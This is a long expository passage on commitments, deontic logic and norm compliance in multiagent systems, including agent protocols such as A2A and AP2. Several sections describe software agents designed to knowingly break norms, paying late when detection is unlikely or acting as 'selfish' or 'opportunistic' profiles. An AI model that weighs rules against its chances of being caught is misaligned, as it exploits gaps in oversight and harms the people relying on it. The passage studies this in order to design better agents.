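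A commitment whose condition refers to other commitments is a metacommitment. Singh claimed in 1999 that a society's metacommitments are its norms. He illustrated the limits of that claim with a driver called Andy, who damages Singh's parked car. If Andy had borrowed the car, he might have pledged to repair any damage. Without a pledge, he might follow a convention of their society that people repair what they damage. If there is no such convention, Andy may still hold himself to the rule that good people fix what they break, and take on a commitment for that reason. This rule is a personal policy rather than a norm, because Andy owes it to nobody. The example implies that an agent can have a standard of conduct that its society lacks.

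### "Ought" as a debt to the group

The buyer owes payment to the seller, but a rule such as "sellers must not pass on buyers' prices" seems to bind each seller generally. Singh represents such an "ought" as a commitment in which the group is the creditor as well as the context:

O(x, G, p) means C(x, G, G, p), where x belongs to G and may not cancel

The seller therefore owes it to the marketplace to keep prices confidential. The seller can't cancel this commitment, delegate it to another firm or assign it. The scheme allows exceptions by letting the marketplace release the seller, for instance when a court demands the figures.

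Traditional deontic logic does not represent the group. Singh shows how to derive its "ought" from his own by saying that x ought to bring about p if x owes it to some group. But he writes "we do not approve of it". A duty of this kind has neither a creditor nor a context, so nobody can release x from it. He also objects that traditional deontic logicians typically studied a single agent, although obligations hold between agents.

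Keeping the group in the formula also helps when an agent belongs to two groups with conflicting demands. Suppose several sellers form a ring to keep prices high in a marketplace that forbids price-fixing. Each member is committed to the ring to keep prices high and to the marketplace to keep them competitive. Naming the groups lets the formula represent these as commitments to different creditors, rather than as a contradiction in which the seller both ought and ought not to keep prices high.

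But this definition makes the ring's demand an "ought" in exactly the same sense as the marketplace's, and it offers no way to rank them. Singh acknowledged that conflicts may require a measure of a commitment's strength, which he did not provide. For the norm-based view, this means that the formula can represent what an agent owes to a group but can't show that the group deserves obedience.

### Hohfeld's pairs

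Singh used the same relation to define Hohfeld's paired legal terms.

| One party has | The other has | In terms of commitments | In the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim | A duty | The second party is committed to the first | Once the saddles arrive, the seller has a claim to 1,200 dollars and the buyer a duty to pay |
| A privilege | An exposure | The first party has made no commitment to the second to refrain | The buyer may also order from a rival, because it never promised not to |
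| A power | A liability | The group is committed to change the second party's commitments or claims if the first asks | The buyer can have the marketplace wipe out the debt if the saddles are faulty |
| An immunity | A disability | The group has made no such commitment to the second party | The seller cannot have the marketplace raise the price after the order |

The group is the creditor in an "ought" but the debtor in a power, so the marketplace owes it to the buyer to act on a justified request. "Liability" here doesn't imply fault or loss. Huhns and Singh point out that a person is also liable to gain a privilege if someone else has the power to grant it. Singh's printed formula for immunity appears to contain an error. He defines immunity in words as freedom from another agent's power, which requires the two parties to change places, as in the table, but the formula leaves them in the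 same order.

Hohfeld thought nobody could satisfactorily define these relations. Singh reduced them to one, commitment, but the 1999 paper doesn't give it a formal semantics either. This reduction lets a programmer who can store and update commitments handle claims and powers with the same mechanism.

### When the records differ

Singh wanted people to check conditions in the world, but a program usually has only messages as evidence. In the architecture of his later slides, each agent computes the state of a commitment from the messages it has sent and received, and there is no central official record.

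Both agents must first be referring to the same promise. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) argues that each instance of a commitment needs its own identifier and fixed terms. If a buyer places two orders for saddles, a payment has to carry the identifier of the order it settles. Fixed terms should prevent an agent from creating a commitment about a fig and discharging it with jam.

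Even with identifiers, two agents can disagree about whether an order is still in force, because messages take time to arrive. Suppose the buyer's agent cancels the saddle order at 10:00 on Thursday, the courier delivers the saddles at 10:05, and the seller's agent receives the cancellation at 10:10. The buyer's record shows that the order ended before the saddles came, while the seller's shows that it was still in force and that the buyer owes 1,200 dollars. Neither agent has made a mistake or lied. If the marketplace has a rule on whether a cancellation takes effect when the buyer sends it or when the seller receives it, that rule settles the matter.

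Researchers call two agents aligned if every commitment in force in the creditor's record is also in force in the debtor's. Otherwise, the creditor may count on something the debtor doesn't know it owes, and is likely to be disappointed. The debtor's record may also contain commitments the creditor doesn't know about, as with Singh's job offer in the post, since these don't harm the creditor's plans.

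*Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) shows how a mismatch can become permanent. A merchant commits to a customer that goods will be shipped within five units of time after payment. A separate shipping company sends them and notifies only the customer. If the notice comes late, the customer's agent records a violation, but the merchant's agent can't because it has received no message. In a second case, the customer pays into escrow, where a third party holds the money. The merchant doesn't learn of the payment, so it doesn't know that it now has to ship.

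The remedy is to forward messages. The customer tells the merchant about the payment into escrow, or the shipper's notice goes to the merchant as well. Tosca automatically works out which messages the agents need to forward, given a set of commitments and an existing protocol. King and colleagues show that agents following the resulting protocol progress toward alignment. Forwarding helps when cooperative parties lack information, but not when a customer sends no notice because a late shipment suits him.

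Current commercial software has the same weakness. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a Google-led standard for purchases by AI agents. Christie, Singh and Chopra (2026) found in *Strabo* that UCP relies, without stating it, on a buyer's platform waiting for an answer before sending its next request. If the platform changes an order and then completes it without waiting, the merchant may process the completion first and sell the buyer the wrong goods. Christie and colleagues rewrote UCP's checkout in a formal language in which a value can't change once an agent has set it, so updating an order means cancelling it and placing a new one. Their agents also completed purchases with Google's sample merchant, so buyers could adopt the stricter version without sellers having to replace their software.

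A failed delegation is harder to repair, because even perfect records don't settle it. Suppose the bank takes over the saddle debt and then fails to pay. Under the 1999 definition, the bank has replaced the buyer as debtor, so the seller can pursue only the bank. In later slides, Singh adds that the original party "may remain on the hook". Designers can ensure this by leaving the buyer's commitment in place and adding a commitment from the bank to the buyer to pay the seller. One payment then discharges both. If the bank defaults, the seller can pursue the buyer, who can pursue the bank.

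### What A2A and AP2 record

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that agents built on language models use to hand tasks to one another. Google developed it, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A standardises four objects: a task, a message, an artifact (whatever the task produced) and a card that describes an agent. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a task has fields for its identifier, the conversation it belongs to, its status, artifacts, message history and free-form metadata. It has no field for a debtor, creditor, antecedent or deadline.

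The possible states of a task resemble those of a commitment, but they don't record whether a promise was kept. A task is "completed" when it finishes successfully, so it could be completed even if saddles promised for Friday arrived on Saturday. A client that asks for work can cancel the task, which is more like a creditor's release than a debtor's cancellation. The agent doing the work can mark the task "rejected" at the start, or later if it determines that it can't or won't continue. Declining a job and abandoning it halfway therefore lead to the same state, though only abandoning it could break a promise. A person may be able to use the message history to tell which happened.

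Developers could add the missing fields. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, note that A2A extensions can add new data and new sets of states. They examined the four official example extensions and found that none provides a tamper-evident log, though one adds identifiers for tracing a request across systems. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) uses A2A to carry negotiation and conflict resolution, but notes that the specification doesn't define them.

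The records in AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, come closer to commitments. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed documents, or mandates. A checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the shopping agent may buy particular items, and a payment mandate proves that it may pay for them. The user can either sign the final purchase directly or sign an open mandate with constraints, such as a maximum price. In the second case, the agent later signs a closed mandate that meets those constraints. The merchant also signs the checkout, and under UCP's *ap2 mandates* the buyer's signature covers the merchant's, so neither side can plausibly claim to have agreed to a different price.

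These documents establish authority and agreed terms at the moment of purchase. The receipts that follow record whether a merchant or payment processor accepted a mandate, but not whether the saddles arrived by Friday. The specification allows the parties to use mandates and receipts as evidence in a dispute, but it does not cover dispute resolution or the delegation of a mandate from one shopping agent to another.

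*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system for language-model agents that keeps fuller records. An agent that delegates work opens a record listing the two parties, the requested outcome, the condition that activates the work, the test for completion, and limits on time and resources. The other agent owes nothing until it accepts. The delegating agent is still bound by its own commitments to whoever gave it the work. If the other agent fails, the delegating agent closes the record and may find a replacement.

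To test this, Nguyen and colleagues divided the tools for each task among several agents so that they had to delegate, and introduced failures in one set of tasks. They report gains over other methods of up to 18.7 points in task performance and 10.2 points on a responsibility score, which averages how often agents reported failures, changed course after them, successfully worked around them and completed the task. Some of the gain in responsibility is to be expected, since agents using the protocol are instructed to report failures. The record includes a debtor, a creditor and a condition, but not Singh's context group. The delegating agent, as creditor, checks whether its helper has met the test for completion, and the helper has no third party to appeal to if it disagrees.

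## Obligations, permissions and prohibitions in formal terms

Besides commitments between particular parties, a marketplace's rulebook contains general rules about what sellers ought to do, may do and must not do. A program that checks conduct against these rules has to work out what follows from them. Deontic logic provides methods for this, but its best-known version cannot properly handle cases in which an agent has violated a norm.

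### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic owes much to modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* explains. In the standard system, OA means "it ought to be the case that A", where A is any statement, such as "the buyer pays". Writing ¬ for "not", logicians define the other two notions from O:

- **Permission:** PA means ¬O¬A. A is permitted if there is no duty to the contrary.
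- **Prohibition:** FA means O¬A. A is forbidden if there is a duty to the contrary.

Deontic logic usually interprets obligation, permission and prohibition using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could go. In an ideal world, everything is as it ought to be. A is obligatory (OA) if it holds in every ideal world, permitted (PA) if it holds in at least one, and forbidden (FA) if it holds in none. If the buyer pays in every ideal world, by card in some and by transfer in others, payment is obligatory and each method is permitted.

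Two principles matter for what follows. With → for "if … then" and ∧ for "and", they are:

- **K:** O(A → B) → (OA → OB)
- **D:** ¬(OA ∧ O¬A)

By axiom K, if it ought to be that B holds whenever A does, and A ought to hold, then B ought to hold. Axiom D rules out contradictory duties. Since no world could satisfy two contradictory duties, D amounts to assuming that at least one ideal world exists.

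The obligation operator O applies to states of affairs and does not specify who must bring them about. In *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation*, Odelstad and Boman (2018) use a version by the philosopher Stig Kanger that adds an operator, Do, for seeing to it that something happens. Shall ¬Do(seller, the record leaks) means that the seller must not leak a buyer's record, while Shall Do(seller, the record does not leak) means that the seller must also keep thieves from getting it. Kanger kept the ban on contradictory duties and thought it acceptable in most contexts.

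### Chisholm's paradox in a privacy case

Suppose a seller's agent holds a record of what the bicycle company has bought and at what price. The agent must not disclose the record to outsiders. If it discloses the record, it must send the company a breach notice. If it doesn't disclose the record, it ought to send no notice, because a false alarm would cause trouble. Suppose also that the agent discloses the record.

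These four statements seem consistent. Let *d* stand for "the agent discloses the record" and *n* for "the agent sends a breach notice". A natural translation makes them contradictory:

| Line | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O¬d | The agent must not disclose |
| 2 | O(¬d → ¬n) | It ought to be that if the agent does not disclose, it sends no notice |
| 3 | d → On | If the agent discloses, it must send a notice |
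| 4 | d | The agent discloses |
| 5 | O¬n | From 1 and 2, by K |
| 6 | On | From 3 and 4 |
| 7 | On ∧ O¬n | From 5 and 6 |
| 8 | ¬(On ∧ O¬n) | Principle D |

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. In classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so a program reasoning from these lines could prove that the seller owes the bicycle company a million euros.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about a man who ought to help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. His duty not to tell them is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that takes effect when somebody has violated another obligation. Such obligations are common in law. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) took its example from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR),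 the European Union's privacy law. A company must process personal data lawfully, and must erase data that it has processed unlawfully. In the example, the company also has a contractual duty to keep lawfully processed data, and has processed some data unlawfully. Tests with automated theorem provers showed that these statements are inconsistent in standard deontic logic. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) identifies the same pattern in Article 20 of that Act, which applies when a high-risk system fails to meet the Act's requirements.

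One might suspect a bad translation. Lines 2 and 3 are both conditionals, and O can govern either the whole conditional or only its second half. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) uses the four resulting combinations as an exercise for students, who find that each is inconsistent or redundant. In the privacy case they come out as follows:

| Line 2 | Line 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
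| O(¬d → ¬n) | d → On | Contradiction |
| O(¬d → ¬n) | O(d → n) | Line 3 is redundant, and the agent ought not to send a notice |
| ¬d → O¬n | d → On | Line 2 is redundant, and the agent ought to send a notice |
| ¬d → O¬n | O(d → n) | Both lines are redundant, and neither duty follows |

O(d → n) is redundant because it follows from line 1 alone. No ideal world contains a disclosure, so "if the agent discloses, it sends a notice" is trivially true in all of them. By the same reasoning, it ought to be that if the agent discloses the record, it also sells copies.

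The third combination at least yields the right duty, but it also produces what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* calls the pragmatic oddity. Together, O¬d and On imply that the agent ought both to keep the record secret and to report having disclosed it.

Giving up principle D doesn't help much. Without D, lines 5 and 6 no longer contradict the logic, but the agent still has both duties. Under the remaining rules, those duties together imply a duty to do the impossible, which in turn implies a duty to perform every action.

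### Conditional obligation

A more promising repair introduces a two-place operator, O(n/d), which means that *n* is obligatory given *d*. To interpret it, logicians rank worlds from better to worse instead of dividing them into ideal and non-ideal ones. O(n/d) is true if the agent sends a notice in all the best worlds among those where it discloses the record.

In the privacy case, the best worlds contain neither a disclosure nor a notice. Worlds with both rank lower, and worlds with a disclosure but no notice rank lower still. This ranking makes all three norms true: O(¬d/⊤), O(¬n/¬d) and O(n/d), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds. The norms remain consistent when the agent discloses the record, and none follows from the others.

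However, a conditional obligation alone doesn't determine what the agent must do now, so the program needs a rule for deriving unconditional duties from conditional ones. One rule, factual detachment, derives On from O(n/d) once *d* is true. Another, deontic detachment, derives O¬n from O(¬n/¬d) and the duty not to disclose. A program that uses both rules can again derive both On and O¬n, as in lines 5 and 6.

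Using factual detachment alone leaves open when a condition produces a duty. Suppose the agent is going to disclose the record tomorrow but can still stop. The philosopher Judith DeCew argued in 1981 that a condition must be settled, not merely true, before it produces a duty. So until the disclosure is unavoidable, the agent ought to keep the record secret and send nothing.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones responded to the problem in 2002 with separate operators for ideal and actual obligations. An agent's actual obligations depend on which facts are fixed, given what it has decided to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes duties too easy to lose. Once the agent decided to leak the record, its actual duty would be to send a notice, and secrecy would be only an ideal obligation. Conditional operators also have their own contrary-to-duty paradoxes, which van der Torre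 and Tan (2003) analyse.

### Input/output logic

Makinson and van der Torre (2007) argue in *What is Input/Output Logic?* that deontic logicians make a mistake when they negate norms and join them with "and" or "or", as if norms were statements of fact. A norm such as "pay within thirty days" can be kept or broken, but it cannot be true or false.

Input/output logic instead stores each norm as a pair (a, x), where *a* is a condition and *x* is what the norm requires under it. The logic then has a modest job, which Makinson and van der Torre compare to that of a secretary:

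1. Take the known facts and everything that follows from them.
2. For each pair whose condition is among these, collect what the norm requires.
3. Add everything that follows from the collected requirements.

The output of a set of norms G for facts A is Cn(G(Cn(A))), where Cn adds all logical consequences. A stronger, reusable version also lets the resulting requirements satisfy the conditions of other norms.

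The privacy rules become (⊤, ¬d), (¬d, ¬n) and (d, n), and the only fact is *d*. Reusable output still gives a contradiction, because the first pair yields ¬d, which triggers the second pair to yield ¬n, while the fact *d* triggers the third pair to yield *n*.

Makinson and van der Torre therefore add a constraint. The program finds the largest subsets of the norms whose output is consistent with the facts. Since the agent has disclosed the record, no such subset can contain (⊤, ¬d), but the other two pairs can stay. Only (d, n) has a condition that holds, so the output is *n*, and the agent must send the notice. If the agent had kept the record secret, all three pairs would stay, and the output would be that it ought neither to disclose the record nor to send a notice. Parent and van der Torre (2015) solve Chisholm's original example this way in *Constrained I/O logics*.

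The method also handles repeated violations. Parent and van der Torre give the example of a person who ought to keep a promise, to apologise if she breaks it, and to be ashamed if she does neither. A marketplace could likewise add the pair (d ∧ ¬n, c), which requires compensation from a seller that discloses a record and sends no notice.

The constrained output contains only what the agent should do next, so the program needs a separate step to record the original breach. It can run the simple version without the constraint and compare what the norms require, ¬*d*, with what the record shows, *d*.

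More seriously, the result can depend on how someone drafts the rules. Makinson and van der Torre consider a holiday cottage that must have neither a fence nor a dog, but must have both a fence and a warning sign if there is a dog. The cottage has a dog. If the drafter writes the first rule as a single norm, the program drops it and requires a fence and a sign. If the drafter splits it into "no fence" and "no dog", the program drops only "no dog". "No fence" then conflicts with the requirement for a fence and a sign, so the program has two incompatible answers. Most people would take the two drafts to mean the same thing. Makinson and van der Torre acknowledge the problem and accept that it may have no unique solution in purely formal terms.

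*A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) presents an open-source reasoner that applies the logic automatically. It translates questions about these norms into Boolean satisfiability (SAT), a standard problem for which fast solvers exist.

### Defeasible deontic logic

Rules often have exceptions. In a defeasible logic, a conclusion holds by default unless further information defeats it. Daniel Bonevac proposed a solution of this kind in 1998. From the first two privacy rules, a program concludes by default that the agent ought not to send a notice. Once it receives the fact of the disclosure, it withdraws that conclusion and derives the duty to send one, because duties based on facts take precedence. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) takes a similar approach in answer set programming, a form of logic programming, by treating norms as constraints that other constraints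 can preempt.

It is difficult to distinguish formally between violating a duty and defeating it. Suppose an agent has a duty to keep a record secret. If a court orders the agent to hand over the record, the order may defeat the duty, in which case the agent does nothing wrong by complying. If the agent leaks the record without such an order, the duty still stands and the agent has violated it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Bonevac's approach can explain this difference. A program that treated every violation as a defeat would never find an agent at fault.

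*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) avoids this by checking derived duties against the facts while retaining the primary duty. In its example, a manager ought to review a budget and ought not to submit it if she hasn't reviewed it. If she skips the review, the duty not to submit takes effect. The program still derives the duty to review when it assumes no facts.

Other defeasible systems write the fallback into the norm itself, using the connective ⊗ to introduce a duty that compensates for a violation. The privacy rule becomes ¬d ⊗ n, which means that the agent must not disclose, and must send a notice if it does. The rule still does not permit the disclosure, but the drafter has to decide which duties compensate for which violations.

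### How a system stores a norm

A program that monitors conduct needs more than a formula with an O in front. The two privacy duties could be stored like this, with a deadline and a payment added for illustration:

| Field | Duty of secrecy | Duty to notify |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer | The seller | The seller |
| Activating condition | The seller holds a record of a buyer's orders | The seller has disclosed the record |
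| Content | The seller does not disclose it to outsiders | The seller sends the buyer a breach notice |
| Deadline | None; the duty lasts as long as the seller holds the record | Three days after the disclosure |
| Consequence of violation | The duty to notify takes effect | The seller owes the buyer 500 euros |

The contrary-to-duty obligation now appears twice, as a consequence in the first column and as a norm of its own in the second. Any duty to do something needs a deadline. Without one, a seller that has sent no notice could always claim that it still intends to send one, and a monitor could never report a violation. A prohibition doesn't need a deadline, because the seller violates it at the moment of disclosure.

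Deadlines raise the question of whether temporal logic could replace deontic logic. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) argued that temporal logic might be unsuitable for real-life norms. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the argument defeats only one translation, which turns "obligatory" into "always true" and "permitted" into "eventually true". That translation would fail anyway, because sellers sometimes do what they ought not to do.

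Some systems store much less information about a norm. Odelstad and Boman reduce it to a pair, with a ground that describes the agent's circumstances and a consequence that states what the agent may or must do. In their example, robots collect nuclear waste on a grid, each at the centre of a protected block of nine squares. Under one norm, if two robots' blocks don't overlap, neither robot may make a move that causes the blocks to overlap by two or three squares.

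Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, represent norms as lists of the joint actions that the system disallows in each state. This is regimentation, in which agents cannot break a norm, so there are no violations to record. They add a memory that lets the list change. Suppose a producer can serve one customer at a time and two customers keep asking. If a fixed list bars the producer from serving one of them, that customer never gets served, and if the list has no restriction, the producer can neglect either. With a memory, the norm can make the producer serve them in turn. Deciding whether a suitable set of norms exists is NP-complete for fixed lists but EXPTIME-complete for changing ones, which means that the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the system.

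### Singh's five types of norm

Singh (2013), in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, gives every norm the same five parts: a subject whom it concerns, an object with respect to whom it arises, an organisation as context, an antecedent and a consequent. This extends the form he had used for commitments. Deadlines either form part of the conditions or end the norm through a timeout. A separate norm specifies the consequence of a violation, and its antecedent is that someone has violated the first norm.

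Singh developed the scheme for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, 400-million-dollar project in which researchers share buoys, underwater vehicles and data. He distinguishes five types of norm:

| Type | Singh's example | When it counts as violated |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A borrower commits to return an instrument within an hour of a request | The antecedent is true and the consequent false |
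| Authorisation | An owner authorises a colleague to use an instrument from 7 to 9 this evening | The consequent is true and the antecedent false |
| Prohibition | An owner forbids a borrower to change an instrument's firmware | Both are true |
| Sanction | An owner would give a borrower who changes the firmware a poor rating | Never |
| Power | An administrator can admit members by creating accounts | The antecedent is true, but an attempt to use the power fails |

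In this scheme, an authorisation to use the instrument between 7 and 9 means "only between 7 and 9", so a colleague who uses it at ten o'clock violates the authorisation. In ordinary speech, we would say the colleague acted without permission. Singh adds that the apparent violation doesn't matter if a broader authorisation covers the same use.

A sanction records what the object would do in response to a breach but does not oblige it to act, so an owner who does not respond to a breach violates nothing. A guarantee that the marketplace operator will punish sellers who leak records requires a separate commitment from the operator.

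An agent can have the power to perform an act without being authorised to perform it. In Singh's example, a system administrator can admit people by creating accounts, but must not do so without approval from the membership department. If she creates an account without approval, it works and the new person is a member, but she has violated the prohibition. The organisation may revoke the account and punish her. Software that treated every unauthorised act as void would fail to recognise that the person was a member before any revocation.

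Singh uses authorisations for actions inside the system, where software can block anything unauthorised. The system can't prevent conduct outside it, such as posting data on another website, so he uses prohibitions for that conduct, and each prohibition needs a sanction.

### Granted permission and mere silence

Standard deontic logic defines permission as the absence of a contrary duty, so anything the rulebook doesn't mention is permitted. Makinson and van der Torre call this negative permission. A positive permission is one that the rulebook grants, expressly or by implication.

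If the marketplace's rules don't mention whether sellers may publish their average prices, sellers may do so only because nobody has forbidden it, and the operator could add a ban without contradicting any existing rule. If the rules state that a seller may show its auditor a buyer's record, a ban on doing so would conflict with that rule. Boella and colleagues point out that designers can represent obligations and prohibitions as constraints on behaviour, but that this does not seem to work for permissions. A permission excludes no behaviour, so it cannot be listed as a constraint.

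Makinson and van der Torre describe two ways in which one positive permission can imply others.

An agent uses forward permission to determine whether it may do something now. The program treats one granted permission as an obligation, adds it to the real obligations and derives what follows. If a seller may show a record to its auditor, and must encrypt any record it shows, it may show the auditor an encrypted copy. The program can use only one permission at a time, because permission to hire either of two auditors doesn't imply permission to hire both.

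Backward permission limits what rule-makers can prohibit. Suppose the rules expressly permit sellers to show records to auditors, but forbid sellers without an access log from showing records to anyone. If the operator then banned access logs, it would in effect ban showing records to auditors. Keeping a log is therefore protected from prohibition, though no rule expressly permits it.

The choice of default matters a good deal for judging agents. If whatever the rules don't forbid is permitted, an agent that commits a harmful act the drafters overlooked has complied. If whatever the rules don't authorise is forbidden, the same agent has violated them, but so has an agent that does something harmless and new. Singh's scheme uses the stricter default inside the system and the looser one outside it.

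### Priority between norms

Contrary-to-duty cases arise after a violation, but norms can also conflict without one, as when one rule requires a seller to keep order records for a year and another requires it to delete them after a month. Constrained input/output logic then yields two largest consistent subsets of the rules, each containing one of the conflicting rules. A cautious program accepts only what both subsets require, which here leaves the seller with no obligation to keep or delete the records. A bold program accepts what either subset requires, so it accepts both obligations.

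When norms conflict, a ranking can determine which ones prevail. Lawyers traditionally prefer the rule from the higher authority, the later rule or the more specific one. Parent and van der Torre show how a program can use such a ranking to compare whole sets of norms. One set is at least as good as another if, for every norm found only in the second, the first has a norm of its own that is at least as strong.

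A puzzle from the philosopher John Horty illustrates this. A priest orders someone to turn the heating on, a bishop orders him to open the window, and a cardinal orders him not to open the window if the heating is on. Nobody can obey all three orders, but any two are compatible. The cardinal outranks the bishop, who outranks the priest, so the best set contains the cardinal's and the bishop's orders. The person therefore opens the window and leaves the heating off, which satisfies the cardinal's order because its condition isn't met.

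Comparing norms only in pairs can give the wrong answer. In another of their examples, a rule that a cancer patient should have chemotherapy outranks a rule that he should not. A still stronger rule requires doctors to keep his white blood cell count high during treatment. If they can't, the preferred set contains the strongest rule and the weakest, the one against chemotherapy, so the doctors should postpone treatment. A program that followed the stronger of the two chemotherapy rules would treat the patient and break the strongest rule.

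All of this assumes the ranking is already known. The traditional legal principles can conflict, and someone then has to rank the principles too. For example, a recent and specific rule may come from a lower authority than an old and general one.

### Violation and wrongdoing

A program with the norms, the facts and the deadline in its records can establish that the seller violated two norms by disclosing a buyer's record on Monday and sending no notice by Thursday. It cannot establish from these derivations whether the norms are ethical, because every derivation above would still hold if *d* stood for undercutting the price-fixing ring and *n* for apologising to it.

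Odelstad and Boman write that they are interested in the logical form of their robots' norms, not in whether the norms are reasonable. Makinson and van der Torre note that people can assess one norm from the standpoint of others, as when they judge a law morally. A programmer could store a moral code as a second set of pairs and test the marketplace's rules against it, but the code, like the rules, would enter the logic as something people have supplied.

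Singh describes a case in which the two judgments differ. A researcher on the ocean project has agreed not to publish joint results on her own. She discovers a severe algae bloom hidden beneath the surface of a bay and reports it to the press. By the test for prohibitions, she has violated the agreement, but the project's sanctioning process absolves her because the violation was necessary to protect public health and safety.

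## How an agent decides whether to comply

The researcher who told the press about the algae bloom knew what she had agreed to, saw that the agreement applied, and broke it to protect the public. A software agent that can break norms needs a way to decide when to follow them. Designers have tried fixed rankings of motives, calculations of reward and penalty, and, more recently, language models that read norms written in ordinary language.

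### Why compliance has to be optional

Suppose the marketplace uses regimentation, making late payment impossible by debiting each buyer's account itself on the thirtieth day after delivery. The record of punctual payments is then no evidence about the bicycle company's purchasing agent, because a program written to pay late, or one with no payment routine at all, would have the same record.

Under regulation, the marketplace instead sends an invoice, and the seller is paid on time only if the purchasing agent's program sends the money. Compliance is then the agent's own doing, in the limited sense that a different decision procedure would have produced a different result. This doesn't imply that the agent understands why paying on time matters.

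A programmer can also put the barrier inside the agent. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) reviews a range of agent designs, most of which do this, for example by filtering out forbidden actions before the agent chooses one. The norm is then regimented for the programmer, because this agent will never knowingly break it, but it is still only regulated for the marketplace, because the marketplace doesn't write its members' programs and another buyer's agent may have no such filter.

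An agent may break a norm for different reasons. Suppose the seller has not been paid by day 31. The purchasing agent may not have recognised the norm, because nobody gave it the thirty-day rule. It may have misapplied the norm by counting the thirty days from the invoice instead of the delivery. Or it may have worked out correctly that payment was due and kept the money anyway. The developer has to supply the missing rule in the first case, correct the calculation in the second, and change how the agent weighs the rule against its other aims in the third. The developer can't tell which of these fixes is needed from an experiment that only counts violations.

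### Ranked motives

Many agent designs use the BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) model. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are what it would like to achieve, and intentions are the plans it has settled on. The BOID architecture adds obligations, which may conflict with the agent's desires or intentions.

Suppose it is day 30 and the purchasing agent believes that the company owes 1,200 dollars for saddles. It has an obligation to pay today and a desire to buy discounted frames tomorrow, but not enough money for both. A BOID agent takes the belief, obligation and desire as inputs and resolves the conflict using an order of priority that its designer fixed in advance. Yan and colleagues call the agent selfish if it puts its desires first, in which case it keeps the money for the frames, and socially responsible if it puts its obligations first and pays the seller.

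This approach is weak because the ranking never changes with the stakes. The socially responsible agent would pay a two-dollar bill on time even if that meant missing an order the factory depended on, and the selfish agent would break any norm for a trivial gain. If the ranking covers only kinds of motive, it also can't resolve a conflict between two obligations, such as paying within thirty days and not overdrawing an account, so the designer has to rank the obligations as well.

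Other BDI designs leave the agent more room for judgment. An extended version of the NoA architecture labels the actions that would violate a norm instead of removing them, so the agent can still knowingly choose one. Nu-BDI agents rank their plans and choose the one that violates the norms least. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) lists social, rebellious and opportunistic among the profiles that López y López and colleagues give their agents.

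A further approach, which Yan and colleagues attribute to Fagundes and colleagues, compares the expected value of keeping a norm with that of breaking it. The agent takes into account what a violation would cost it and how likely others are to detect it. In the simplest case, it breaks the norm when

gain from violating > probability of detection × cost if detected

Suppose the company gains 40 dollars by paying late and faces a fine of 200 dollars. If the marketplace detects one late payment in ten, the expected fine is 20 dollars, so the agent pays late. If it detects one in four, the expected fine is 50 dollars, so the agent pays on time. Unlike a BOID agent, this agent takes the stakes into account, but its good conduct depends on how well others monitor it. It knows the norm and applies it correctly in both cases, so when it pays late, it violates a norm it has recognised.

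### Adding users' values

In 2020, Nirav Ajmeri and colleagues presented Elessar, a design for agents that know the norms and also weigh the values of the people they affect. Elessar uses the kind of calculation that led Frank's agent to share his location only with his mother, Grace, because that option had the best combination of total shortfall and largest single shortfall.

In Frank's case, the decision depended on the weights. His aunt Hope's privacy counted three times as much as anything else. If her privacy had counted the same as everything else, sharing with everyone would have had a total shortfall of 1.5, against 2.0 for sharing with common friends and 3.0 for sharing only with Grace. The largest single shortfall would have been 1.0 for all three options. With the same facts about Hope and the visit, Frank's agent would therefore have told everyone where he was.

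The calculation also fails to protect Frank's commitment to Grace, because it has no term for it. If Frank could share his location with nobody, doing so would break the commitment, but the agent would reject that option only if it served people's pleasure, recognition or safety badly enough. A designer could exclude options that break commitments before the calculation begins, or count each breach as a further shortfall. The first approach would prevent Frank's agent from breaking a promise even in an emergency, and the second would require someone to decide how much weight to give a promise.

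### A supervisor for Pac-Man

BOID and Elessar agents decide by rules that their designers wrote. An agent trained by reinforcement learning instead learns by trial and error, using numerical rewards for its actions to estimate the total reward it can expect from each action in each situation. If the rewards don't reflect the norms, the agent will learn to break norms whenever doing so increases its total reward.

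In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues demonstrated a remedy in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using the game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze eating food pellets while two ghosts wander at random. A ghost that catches him ends the game, but after he eats a power pellet the ghosts become "scared" and he can eat them for 200 points each. In the "vegan" version, he must not eat ghosts. The highest possible score is 2,170 if he eats ghosts and 1,370 if he doesn't, so an agent that only maximizes points has a strong incentive to break the norm.

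The researchers left the trained agent's estimates as they were and added a supervisor that checks its options at every step:

1. The game reports where Pac-Man and the ghosts are, whether the ghosts are scared, and which moves are possible.
2. The supervisor translates these facts and the norms into a defeasible deontic logic.
3. A theorem prover derives which moves the norms forbid, and the supervisor removes them.
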